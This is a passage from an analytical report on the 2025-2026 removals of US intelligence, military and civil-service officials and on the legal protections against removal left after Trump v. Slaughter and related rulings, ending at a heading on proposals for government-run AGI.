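Other evidence suggests that loyalty mattered. Pulte had reportedly promised to remove officials who favored Democrats, and a source told NBC News that the first day's removals were "deep state" firings. Trump said, "I think there are a lot of people in there that shouldn't be there" (Banco (2026), in *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*). The cuts were also uneven. The National Counterterrorism Center lost few people, while about 20 staff left the much smaller National Intelligence Council, some by choice. Those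 who left included the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Pulte's office put the official who oversaw the council on leave.

The council was an unlikely place to find waste, since producing assessments for all the agencies is one of the few jobs that only the DNI's office does. It had also contradicted Trump on Venezuela the year before. This part of the cuts looks like a continuation of the 2025 purge, although the motive for any one removal is unproven. Sending hundreds of borrowed officers home looks more like the downsizing that Republicans had wanted for years. Unlike Stansfield Turner's CIA cuts in 1977, these cuts had no published formula that would let outsiders distinguish a purge from downsizing.

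Pulte's removal of Gabbard's political appointees differs from the other removals because a new chief often brings in a new team. But the appointees included Will Ruger, the deputy who oversaw both the council and the president's daily brief and had worked for a think tank that opposes military intervention abroad (Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026)). Factional rivalry within the administration could explain his removal just as well as a demand for personal loyalty could.

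Some of the cuts went too far even for the next director, Clayton. By November he was asking former staff to return, mainly those whom Pulte or Gabbard had sent back to their agencies, according to an NBC News report quoted in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). He could reverse these cuts fairly easily because the people still worked for the government, but he could not do the same for officers who had retired or lost their clearances.

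### What a DNI could do with the office

The DNI does not run spies or make arrests, but Curlee and Feinberg think a loyal DNI could still turn the office against Americans in several ways. The director could make domestic groups a collection priority for the agencies, or steer analysts toward finding that such a group takes orders from abroad, which would let the agencies use foreign intelligence powers against it. The office also writes the rules for buying location and browsing data from private brokers, which agencies can do without a warrant.

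Curlee and Feinberg also fear that a DNI could release selected intelligence to cast doubt on an election. These are warnings, and they do not show that Pulte did any of this. Their strongest point is that the ombudsman in the DNI's office, who hears analysts' complaints about political pressure, reports to the same leaders who would apply that pressure.

Control of the coordinating office gave Gabbard access to a great deal of intelligence but only limited power over the other agencies. She feuded with the CIA for months. One of her aides, a CIA insider, testified that the agency had obstructed her inquiries into the origins of COVID-19 and other matters, which the CIA denied.

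### The national cyber director

On November 19, 2026, Sean Cairncross left his post as national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates the government's defenses against hackers. He had been involved in some of the administration's AI decisions. Over the summer, he held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders after the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company's most advanced models offline.

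Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Cairncross was leaving amicably. He did not want to serve another two years, they wrote, and was leaving so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. By the next day, Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, had reported that Stephen Miller, one of Trump's closest aides, pushed for Cairncross's removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*, quoted a source as saying Trump had "fully supported" firing him.

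If Miller's reported reason is the true one, Cairncross's removal was close to the opposite of a loyalty purge. He had been a senior official at the Republican National Committee, so there was little doubt about his party loyalty. His acting successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer. A week of major technology outages, including a nationwide halt to flights, had just given the White House a reason to value expertise more.

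## 2025 and 2026: Removals in the armed forces

On January 21, 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, the administration dismissed Admiral Linda Fagan, who ran the Coast Guard and was the first woman to lead a military service. It cited "leadership deficiencies" and operational failures. An official also mentioned her "excessive" focus on diversity programs (Reuters, *Unusually broad shake-up hits US military leadership under Trump*, 2026). Pete Hegseth became defense secretary four days later. By late October 2026, nearly two dozen generals, admirals and other military leaders had lost their jobs or retired under pressure under him (Miller, *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner*, 2026).

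### General Brown and the Joint Chiefs

Trump fired General C.Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on February 21, 2025. Brown's term was due to end in September 2027. Five other generals and admirals lost their posts in the same shake-up, which Reuters called unprecedented. They included Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the first woman to lead the Navy. Hegseth called Brown honorable but "not the right man for the moment". Before taking office, Hegseth had said that Brown should go, along with anyone else involved in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, according to Axios' *The other regime change*.

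Trump replaced Brown with Dan Caine, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Caine had held none of the posts that the law requires of a chairman, so Trump waived the requirement. Trump had told audiences that Caine once put on a "Make America Great Again" hat in Iraq. Caine denied wearing one at his confirmation hearing, and the Senate confirmed him in April.

A president has a strong claim to choose his closest military adviser. But Brown had no known dispute with Trump over an order, and no known investigation preceded his removal. The reported objection was that he had supported diversity programs, which were government policy at the time. That is a test of political views more than of personal loyalty to Trump, but it would still remove officers for having served the previous president.

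### The Army's leaders

On April 2, 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran, Hegseth told General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, to retire immediately. He also removed General David Hodne, who ran the Army's training and modernization, and Major General William Green, its chief chaplain. Hegseth gave no reason for removing George, but two officials told Reuters that it stemmed from tensions between Hegseth and Dan Driscoll, the Army's civilian secretary. If so, George's removal looks more like rivalry between two Trump appointees than a purge on Trump's behalf.

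Other senior officers left early without a public dismissal. The table includes both kinds of departure and is based mainly on a list in *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026).

| Officer and date | Post | How they left | Stated reason | Reported reason or context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.Q. Brown, February 2025 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Fired | "Not the right man for the moment" | Hegseth had objected to his support for DEI |
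| Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, February 2025 | Top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | Fired | Not well suited to the jobs | Hegseth had called military lawyers "roadblocks" |
| Shoshana Chatfield, April 2025 | US representative on NATO's military committee | Fired | "Loss of confidence in her ability to lead" | Unclear |
| David Allvin, August 2025 | Air Force chief of staff | Announced early retirement, halfway through his term | None | Unclear |
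| Alvin Holsey, October 2025 | Head of Southern Command | Stepped down early | None | His command had begun striking alleged drug boats weeks before |
| Randy George, April 2026 | Army chief of staff | Told to retire | None | Hegseth's feud with Driscoll |
| Christopher Donahue, 2026 | Army commander in Europe and Africa | Resigned after 18 months | None | Some saw him as linked to the Biden administration |
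| Brett Sylvia, October 2026 | Chief planner on the Joint Staff | Fired | Leaking classified information | The same; federal investigation under way |

Trump and Hegseth had also removed the directors of the NSA and the DIA in 2025.

### One in five generals?

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth told junior officers and enlisted leaders that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals "through firing or position cuts", in the words of CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026). An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026), instead described the cuts as a plan that the services had until January 1, 2027, to complete.

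The available numbers support the second version. The day before the speech, 841 generals and admirals were on active duty, according to ABC News' *Hegseth targets military's top brass for deeper cuts* (2026). If a fifth had already gone, the military would have started with about 1,050, but Fortune (2025) put the total at about 800 in May 2025. The number of officers differs slightly from the number of posts, but not by enough to explain that gap.

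Hegseth had ordered the first cuts in May 2025, telling the services to abolish at least 20 percent of active-duty four-star posts, 20 percent of generals' posts in the National Guard and 10 percent of general and admiral posts overall. That meant about nine four-star posts, 80 lower-ranking ones and 33 in the Guard, according to OPB's *Hegseth's plan to cut senior military jobs could hit more than 120* (2025). The doubled target would remove about 170 active-duty generals and admirals and leave around 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026). On December 1, a month before the deadline, Myers reported in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (2026) that neither Hegseth's office nor the services would say whether they were on track to meet it.

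So firings account for only a small part of the reduction. Even if all of the nearly two dozen people in Miller's count were active-duty officers, they would make up less than 3 percent of the total. The services had already been shrinking their senior ranks, partly by merging commands so that one general does the work of two. They can also downgrade a command so that someone of lower rank leads it. It was unclear exactly how they would make the new cuts, according to ABC News. Abolishing a post doesn't necessarily end its holder's career or reflect anyone's opinion of the holder, but it could still be used selectively. The first order came with few guidelines, according to Defense One's *Hegseth orders elimination of 10% of general, admiral jobs* (2025), so outsiders have no published formula to check the choices against.

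The firings were few but concentrated at the top. Between February 2025 and April 2026, Trump and Hegseth removed three of the eight members of the Joint Chiefs (Brown, Franchetti and George), and a fourth, Allvin, retired early.

Earlier administrations usually removed senior commanders one or two at a time and gave a reason. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney fired the Air Force's chief of staff, Michael Dugan, for discussing plans for war with Iraq in front of reporters. In 2008 Robert Gates removed the Air Force's chief of staff and its civilian secretary after the service mishandled nuclear weapons. Rates of removal are hard to compare exactly because records list many forced departures as ordinary retirements.

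Plans to shrink the senior ranks are less unusual. The Senate once proposed abolishing a quarter of general and admiral posts, also about 170 jobs. In *Reducing the Number of Active Duty General/Flag Officers*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, called that number excessive because the Pentagon had already made large reductions.

### Who tells a commander that an order is unlawful

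The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a judge advocate general, who is the service's most senior uniformed lawyer and leads its other military lawyers. These lawyers work on commanders' staffs and advise on questions such as whether a target is legitimate or whether troops may detain civilians. They can't veto an order, but a commander who goes ahead after a lawyer has called an order illegal will find it harder to claim later that it was an honest mistake.

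Hegseth fired Berger and Plummer in February 2025. The Navy's equivalent post was already vacant, so the Army, Navy and Air Force all needed new top lawyers at once. Federal law bars Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice of the judge advocates general or the lawyers under them, but it doesn't stop the administration from replacing a judge advocate general whose advice it dislikes.

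Hegseth, a former infantry officer, had long argued that overcautious lawyers endangered soldiers by restricting when they could shoot. A defense secretary may reasonably want lawyers who allow everything the law allows. But legal advice to commanders is mostly secret, so the public can't tell whether a lawyer lost a job for being too cautious or for giving correct advice.

In September 2025 the military began striking boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. A year later, strikes there and in the Pacific had killed more than 200 people. Critics disputed the strikes' legality. According to the Omaha Daily Record, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told the *New York Times* that serving troops had come to her worried about their own liability. No public evidence shows that the new judge advocates general gave different advice on the strikes than Berger and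 Plummer would have.

### Blocked promotions

A promotion board is a panel of senior officers that chooses whom to promote. For the lowest rank of general or admiral, its list goes through the civilian leadership to the president and then to the Senate. The board gives an officer some protection against a hostile politician, because the people who make the first decision know the work and compare many candidates' records.

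In 2026 Hegseth removed names from the Army's and the Navy's latest lists for that rank. He took four colonels off the Army's list, including two Black officers and two women. The Navy's board apparently chose 31 officers, but the final list had 22, according to *Defense secretary's Navy flag board actions are unprecedented and deeply troubling* (Cordle, 2026). Cordle, a retired Navy captain, wrote that no defense secretary in recent decades had taken such drastic action.

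The officers Hegseth cut from the Navy's promotion list included white men as well as women and Black officers. ABC News' *Hegseth blocks promotion of several Navy officers to 1-star rank* (2026) cites sources who gave various reasons for the cuts, including involvement in DEI programs. The sources also said that Hegseth had tried to get one of his military aides promoted, but the board could not consider the aide because he had not held a major command. The board's rules kept an unqualified candidate off the list but could not stop Hegseth from removing qualified officers.

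Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that promotions go to "those who have earned them" and that the department never considers race or gender. But the board had judged that these officers had earned promotion, and the Pentagon did not explain publicly what the board had missed.

The blocked promotions affect many more people than the 13 or so officers involved. Colonels and Navy captains know who was on course for promotion and can guess why it stopped. Officers often don't choose their assignments, and one who ran a diversity program in 2022 was carrying out the administration's policy at the time. If that work can end a career three or four years later, younger officers have a reason, even without an order from Hegseth, to avoid any task that the next administration might dislike and to find a political patron.

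### The chief planner

At the end of October 2026, Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy, plans and policy, while Trump was considering whether to restart attacks on Iran. Sylvia's predecessor, Joseph McGee, had left the post about a year earlier after months of reported clashes with Hegseth.

The first explanations conflicted. One source told ABC News that Hegseth had lost confidence in Sylvia. The Joint Staff thanked Sylvia for "distinguished service", but withdrew the tribute after senior Pentagon officials said that Hegseth had fired him for leaking. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) cited a Pentagon official who said that Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests. The next week, *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026) put the number at four.

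According to the internal Pentagon report described to Caputo, Sylvia admitted on video that he had briefed a *Wall Street Journal* reporter on aid to Ukraine, using notes from a secret document. He also allegedly shared classified information about Iran, and he said he had deleted his messages with the reporter. The Pentagon referred him for prosecution, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* (2026).

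If the report is accurate, almost any defense secretary would have fired him. An investigation preceded the firing and a court can test the reason for it, so on current evidence this removal does not belong with the loyalty purges. The polygraphs add little to the evidence against him, since courts-martial do not accept them. Some lawyers thought the Pentagon might have broken privacy law by disclosing the results (CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026)). The alleged admissions are much stronger evidence, but the public knows of them only through anonymous officials.

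Investigators also said that Sylvia had spoken to a *New York Times* reporter about Hegseth's unexplained removals of other officers, and treated this as possible "conduct unbecoming of an officer". The conversation may have broken the rules, but the information seems more embarrassing to Hegseth than dangerous to the country.

### The administration's reasons and the objections

Hegseth's main argument for cutting posts was that the military had become top-heavy. In May 2025 he said that the country had 12 million troops in the Second World War under 17 four- and five-star officers, and now had 2.1 million under 44 (Axios' *Hegseth orders 20% cut to top military ranks* (2025)). That is about 700,000 troops per top officer then and 48,000 now. The comparison is crude because the number of commands also depends on alliances, regions and technology. Still, people outside Trump's circle have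 made the same complaint for years. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, supported efficiency in principle but said personnel decisions should rest on facts.

Hegseth's explanation also changed. In 2025 he said the cuts were "not a slash-and-burn exercise meant to punish high-ranking officers". In his 2026 speech he called them "accountability" and said that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there. He had first described a reorganization but was now describing the removal of people for their views.

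He also defended the firings by arguing that a president deserves military advisers he trusts and that earlier presidents had replaced theirs too. That is a good argument for replacing a chairman. It is weaker for service lawyers, whose advice is useful partly because it may be unwelcome, and weaker still for captains and colonels whom the president will probably never meet.

Five former defense secretaries, including Jim Mattis, who had served Trump, asked Congress to hold hearings on the February 2025 dismissals. Amy McGrath, a former Marine officer who has run for the Senate as a Democrat, was more concerned about the officers who remained. In *The Pentagon Purge Is Making America Weaker* (2026), she argued that these officers learn from the firings that they will lose their jobs if they give unwelcome advice or show too little personal loyalty.

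A classic distinction drawn by the political scientist Samuel Huntington helps explain the disagreement. He argued in 1957 that civilians can control an army either by leaving officers free to run their profession in return for staying out of politics, or by filling the officer corps with people who share the government's outlook. Both methods make the army obey the current government, but the second makes it less neutral toward the next one. A new president then inherits officers whom a rival chose for their politics, and has a reason to remove them.

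### Would troops refuse an unlawful order?

American troops must obey lawful orders and disobey clearly unlawful ones. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members about this duty between June 13 and June 30, 2025, before the boat strikes began. *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?*, the researchers' article for Katie Couric Media, reports that only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment. The remaining 80 percent matches the share that UMass Amherst (2025) described as understanding their duty to disobey orders that violate the Constitution, human rights or humanitarian law.

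The survey also asked people to describe unlawful orders in their own words. Just over 40 percent gave specific examples, although some of the others may have had one in mind. The most common example was harming civilians, which 26 percent mentioned, and another 15 percent named violations such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops (Asia Times).

These answers are reassuring about what troops know, but they can't show what troops would do, which Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, called "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. A survey respondent doesn't face an angry superior or a court-martial for guessing wrong. Respondents also gave flagrant examples, whereas a real order is more likely to come with a claim that the target is a terrorist and an assurance that lawyers have approved it.

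*Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty*, published by Talking Points Memo, says that troops learn to obey and get no training in legal nuances. Outside the most obvious cases, their willingness to refuse therefore depends on someone with legal training telling them or their commander that an order is unlawful. This makes the independence of the service lawyers more important than the 80 percent figure might suggest.

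### Evidence on performance and candor

The war with Iran does not clearly support or contradict the research on coup-proofing. By the end of September 2026, after seven months, the two sides were in a stalemate over the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth said that US forces had destroyed Iran's navy, air force and defense systems, yet Iran could still fire missiles and threaten shipping. But the same military had captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Trump's choice of war aims, shortages of interceptor missiles and Iran's strategy all affected the result in Iran, and nobody knows how Brown or George would have changed it.

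Driscoll, who left the administration in September 2026, gave the most direct warning about ability. People familiar with the matter told ABC News that he had repeatedly told the White House that Hegseth's firings and blocked promotions were leaving the Army with too few experienced officers for future senior commands. Driscoll knew the Army's candidates well, but he had also been feuding with Hegseth. The shortage he described would take years to affect results, because the Army will draw its top commanders of the 2030s from today's new one-star generals.

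There is less evidence about candor. Hegseth set up a task force to find leakers and used polygraphs widely on senior officials, which would discourage many officers from talking to reporters. It is harder to establish whether officers have also become less frank with Hegseth and Trump, because outsiders don't know what the same people would have said under different leaders. Pillar made this point about CIA analysts.

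*America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in late 2026. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and the unpopular war with Iran also took place between the two polls, so the fall can't be attributed to the removals alone.

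## 2025 and 2026: Which legal protections against removal remain

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, from removal at will. The ruling did not reduce the job security of FBI directors or intelligence chiefs, because they already had no for-cause protection. However, it nearly ruled out an idea Senator Robert Byrd raised in the 1970s, an independent agency whose director a president could fire only for cause. The remaining protections are weaker rules about notice, temporary appointments, security clearances and civil service appeals.

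### From Myers to Slaughter

The case depended on two older rulings. President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, although an 1876 law required the Senate's consent. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that presidents cannot execute the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who do it for them.

Nine years later the Court made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without accusing him of misconduct. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court held unanimously that commissioners exercised no executive power, only "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" powers, so Congress could limit their removal to cases of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model.

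The Court later weakened the exception. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive by modern standards, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the exception to new kinds of agency. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because of *Humphrey's Executor*.

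In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts said that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Presidents must therefore be able to remove its members at will, as they can anyone else under their "general administrative control".

### The case for at-will removal

Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of executive power to "a President". In 1787 most state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers worried that executives who shared power could blame one another. They chose a single president so that voters would know who was responsible. A president needs assistants, but assistants who can defy the president and keep their jobs are using power that nobody elected them to use. Removal at will makes them accountable to voters through the president.

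Roberts also relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress. The House deleted words that made the secretary of foreign affairs removable by the president. Supporters of the change thought the words might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had.

There is also a practical argument that job protection does not keep politics out of an agency. Roberts quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, to show that officials who are free of the president may come to depend more on Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion agreeing with Roberts, used Humphrey as an example. Humphrey seems to have won his seat through loyalty to the Republican Party and ties to lumber companies that had suffered from an FTC investigation. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, put the constitutional argument more simply in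 NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). He said that every agency has to belong to one of the three branches, so none was ever truly independent.

Some of these arguments are stronger for security agencies than for the FTC. A for-cause rule would have made J. Edgar Hoover even harder to dismiss, because a president would have needed proof of misconduct and Hoover controlled most of the evidence. Voters who elect a president to end a war or a surveillance program can also reasonably expect them to replace officials who would keep it going.

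The argument is weaker where secrecy keeps voters from judging how a president uses the power. At-will removal makes this worse because it requires no public reason.

### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president and leaves the matter to Congress and the president. She read the 1789 debate more narrowly, arguing that it settled whether presidents could remove officials but not whether Congress could limit the reasons. In 1790 Congress put the chief justice and the vice president on a five-member commission to manage the national debt, and the president could not fire either of them from his main job. Roberts answered that a president could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor found no evidence that any president had done so.

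She accepted that accountability matters but said the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality. Presidents could already influence the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and removing commissioners for misconduct. She also thought at-will removal would defeat Congress's other safeguards. The law allows no more than three of the five commissioners from one party, but a president can fire everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

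Sotomayor's historical evidence shows that Congress experimented with independence early on, but few of her early examples closely resemble a modern commission. Her argument about party balance is stronger, because Trump had already done what she described.

### What the ruling left open

Most senior officials below an agency's head are "inferior officers", meaning they work under someone other than the president. In 1886 the Court held that Congress could protect such officers from removal when a department head appoints them. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld the same kind of protection for independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials. Congress created that position by law after President Nixon had Archibald Cox fired. *Slaughter* did not overrule either decision.

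The opinion's reasoning may still threaten civil service protections. Roberts quoted James Madison's remark that even the "lowest officers" should depend on the president, and the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic extends to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

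The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) also describes as unsettled whether a president can personally fire an inferior officer appointed by a department head. Nixon went through the Justice Department to dismiss Cox, which gave Elliot Richardson and William Ruckelshaus the chance to refuse. If a president can fire such an officer directly, refusals like theirs will no longer delay the dismissal.

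### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who later became acting Director of National Intelligence, had accused her of mortgage fraud. In the Federal Reserve's 111-year history, no president had tried to fire a governor before. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause".

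In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Trump had argued that his social media post calling on her to resign was notice enough. The Court also held that judges can review whether a president's stated cause is good enough, considering how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the job. It did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump could still try again to remove her with a proper hearing.

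The Court relied on history to uphold the Federal Reserve's protection. The directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, answered to private stockholders. The president appointed only 5 of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, which followed in 1816. Roberts wrote that the founders feared even the suspicion that politicians were manipulating the currency, and that the Federal Reserve continued this tradition. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that leaving its status in doubt could cause economic turmoil. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that presidents should be able to remove its governors at will too (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

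A new body, such as an oversight board for an AGI project, could hardly claim the same history. The founders left no similar tradition of military or intelligence work outside the president's control, and the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Importance alone would not be enough to protect the board, since Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power safety, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would probably not work either, because the Court said it was not approving new regulatory powers that had little to do with monetary policy.

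### Inspectors general

A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, in emails citing "changing priorities". He gave Congress neither the notice nor the detailed reasons.

Eight of the inspectors general Trump fired in January 2025 sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law, but she refused to put them back in their jobs. She reasoned that reinstatement would achieve little, because he could send Congress the required notice and fire them again 30 days later.

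Unlike in Cook's case, a president who gives the full 30 days' notice can remove an inspector general without a good reason. The notice period could still be useful, because it gives Congress time to ask what the inspector general was investigating. That benefit disappears if a president can skip the notice without being ordered to reverse the firing.

The 2022 law's rules on temporary replacements are a more practical safeguard. An acting inspector general must normally be the departing official's deputy or a senior employee of another inspector general's office, so a president can't simply install an outside loyalist for several months, as he can at the head of an intelligence agency.

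### Acting officials

The Vacancies Act let Richard Grenell and Pulte run the DNI's office without being confirmed as DNI, and it is much looser for most other posts. Its 210-day limit on acting service also restarts if a nomination fails.

The act applies when an official dies, resigns or is otherwise unable to serve. It does not mention firing, and the courts have not clearly settled whether firing counts. A president can often avoid the question by asking for a resignation, as Trump did with Jeff Sessions in 2018.

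If someone serves unlawfully, the act voids certain decisions that only the holder of that office may make. Most duties can be delegated, so this rule covers few decisions. Someone also has to challenge the appointment in court. Lindsey Halligan was appointed as a prosecutor under a different law, and James Comey and Letitia James could challenge her appointment because she had indicted them. Someone secretly targeted by an acting intelligence chief might never know to challenge the appointment.

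### Clearances and the CIA

Clearances are harder to protect because courts are reluctant to second-guess decisions about whom to trust with secrets. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of old criminal convictions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the civil service appeals board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether its judgment was right. The Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding who should get one requires predictions that outsiders are poorly placed to make.

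This is sensible for an ordinary security risk, since a judge should not require a leak before letting an agency act. But it also lets a leader dismiss a protected employee by revoking a clearance the job requires.

Two limits on revoking security clearances remain. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but complaints go through inspectors general, whose jobs are insecure. Some judges will hear claims that a revocation violated the Constitution. In December 2025, one judge ordered the government to stop enforcing Trump's revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

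The Court considered the CIA director's power to dismiss staff in another 1988 case, *Webster v. Doe*. The agency had fired a technician after he told it he was gay. The Court held that judges could not review whether the dismissal served the national interest, because Congress had left that to the director. They could still hear a claim that the dismissal was unconstitutional. A CIA officer fired for supporting the wrong party could therefore sue, but would have to prove the motive, and much of the evidence might be classified.

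### Schedule Policy/Career

Most civil servants can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump's 2020 Schedule F order, which President Biden revoked, would have removed that right from career officials who influence policy. Trump restored the order on his first day back in office and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule in February 2026.

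The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) argues that supervisors find it very hard to remove employees who perform badly, misbehave or deliberately undermine a president's directives. The jobs it covers remain career posts with nonpartisan hiring, but their holders can be dismissed at will. Of the 40,500 comments the office received on its proposal, 94 percent opposed it.

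It also argues that the Pendleton Act, which introduced merit hiring in 1883, left most removals at will because its drafters thought presidents would have little reason to fire people for political purposes if they could not give the jobs to supporters. Merit hiring was a good answer to the patronage of the 1880s, but it is weaker against a leader who wants to remove people who might object, because such a leader gains something even if the job stays empty.

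The rule bans loyalty tests, patronage and political discrimination. Employees do not have to support the president personally, but they must carry out the administration's policies. Enforcement is the main weakness. As the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, these employees fall outside the law under which the Office of Special Counsel, a separate watchdog, investigates political retaliation. The rule instead requires each agency to have its own policy against such abuses, so an employee who suspects they were fired over a loyalty test would have to complain to the agency that fired them.

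The administration estimated that about 50,000 posts, roughly 2 percent of the federal workforce, would move to the new schedule. The number could grow, because the rule does not define which posts influence policy, and earlier instructions included people who merely circulate unpublished policy proposals. The rule should have less direct effect on the FBI, CIA, NSA and DIA than on other agencies, because most of their employees never had the usual right of appeal, although veterans at the FBI, NSA and DIA have it. The rule matters more for civilians elsewhere in the Pentagon and in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

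By late March 2026, unions were pursuing two lawsuits. The National Treasury Employees Union was waiting for Trump to sign an order moving specific posts before it filed a new version of its complaint in Washington. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and four other unions were suing in Maryland. One issue is whether the change is "necessary", as the law requires for exceptions to ordinary civil service rules. An appeals court once rejected a smaller reclassification because the personnel office had not justified it. This time the president will move the posts himself, which may make the moves harder to challenge because the main law on unreasonable agency decisions does not apply to presidents.

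### What Congress can still do

*Slaughter* limits Congress's power to protect officials from removal, but Congress still decides which agencies exist, what they may do and how much they can spend. The Congressional Research Service's reports on *Slaughter* and Schedule Policy/Career describe most of the options in this table.

| Option | How it would restrain a president | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
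| Require Senate confirmation for more posts | Senators could reject or bargain over successors | The president can use acting officials |
| Set a quorum for a board | The board could not act with too few members | Firings or vacancies could paralyze it |
| Require a supermajority vote | A board balanced by party would need a minority member's agreement | The president could fire minority members |
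| Require procedures | An agency would have to give reasons, notice or a hearing before acting | Courts may offer no useful remedy |
| Limit funding | Officials could not spend money on a stated purpose, such as reclassifying jobs | Secret spending is hard to check |
| Divide powers | No single agency could carry out a sensitive action alone | The president can fire the head of each executive agency involved |

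Quorum and supermajority rules would work best if Congress combined them. Suppose a five-member board has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to approve an action. If the president fires the two minority members, the remaining three cannot approve anything. The president could nominate more compliant replacements, but if Congress also barred acting members, the Senate would have to confirm them. These rules restrain a president who needs the board's approval, but they would help one who wants to keep a board from stopping or investigating something, because firing its members would leave it unable to act.

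Dividing power is more reliable when part of it lies outside the executive branch. A president cannot fire the judges who approve wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. Congress could therefore have its own watchdog inspect a security agency and report what it finds. The watchdog could not order the agency to stop, and it would need the agency's cooperation to see classified material.

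All these options except the Senate's votes on nominees require legislation, which a president can veto. Gorsuch warned that Congress can give away a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back. Congress therefore has the most leverage before it authorizes or funds a new program, while the president still needs its agreement.

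## 2024 to 2026: Proposals for government-run AGI and how one could be captured

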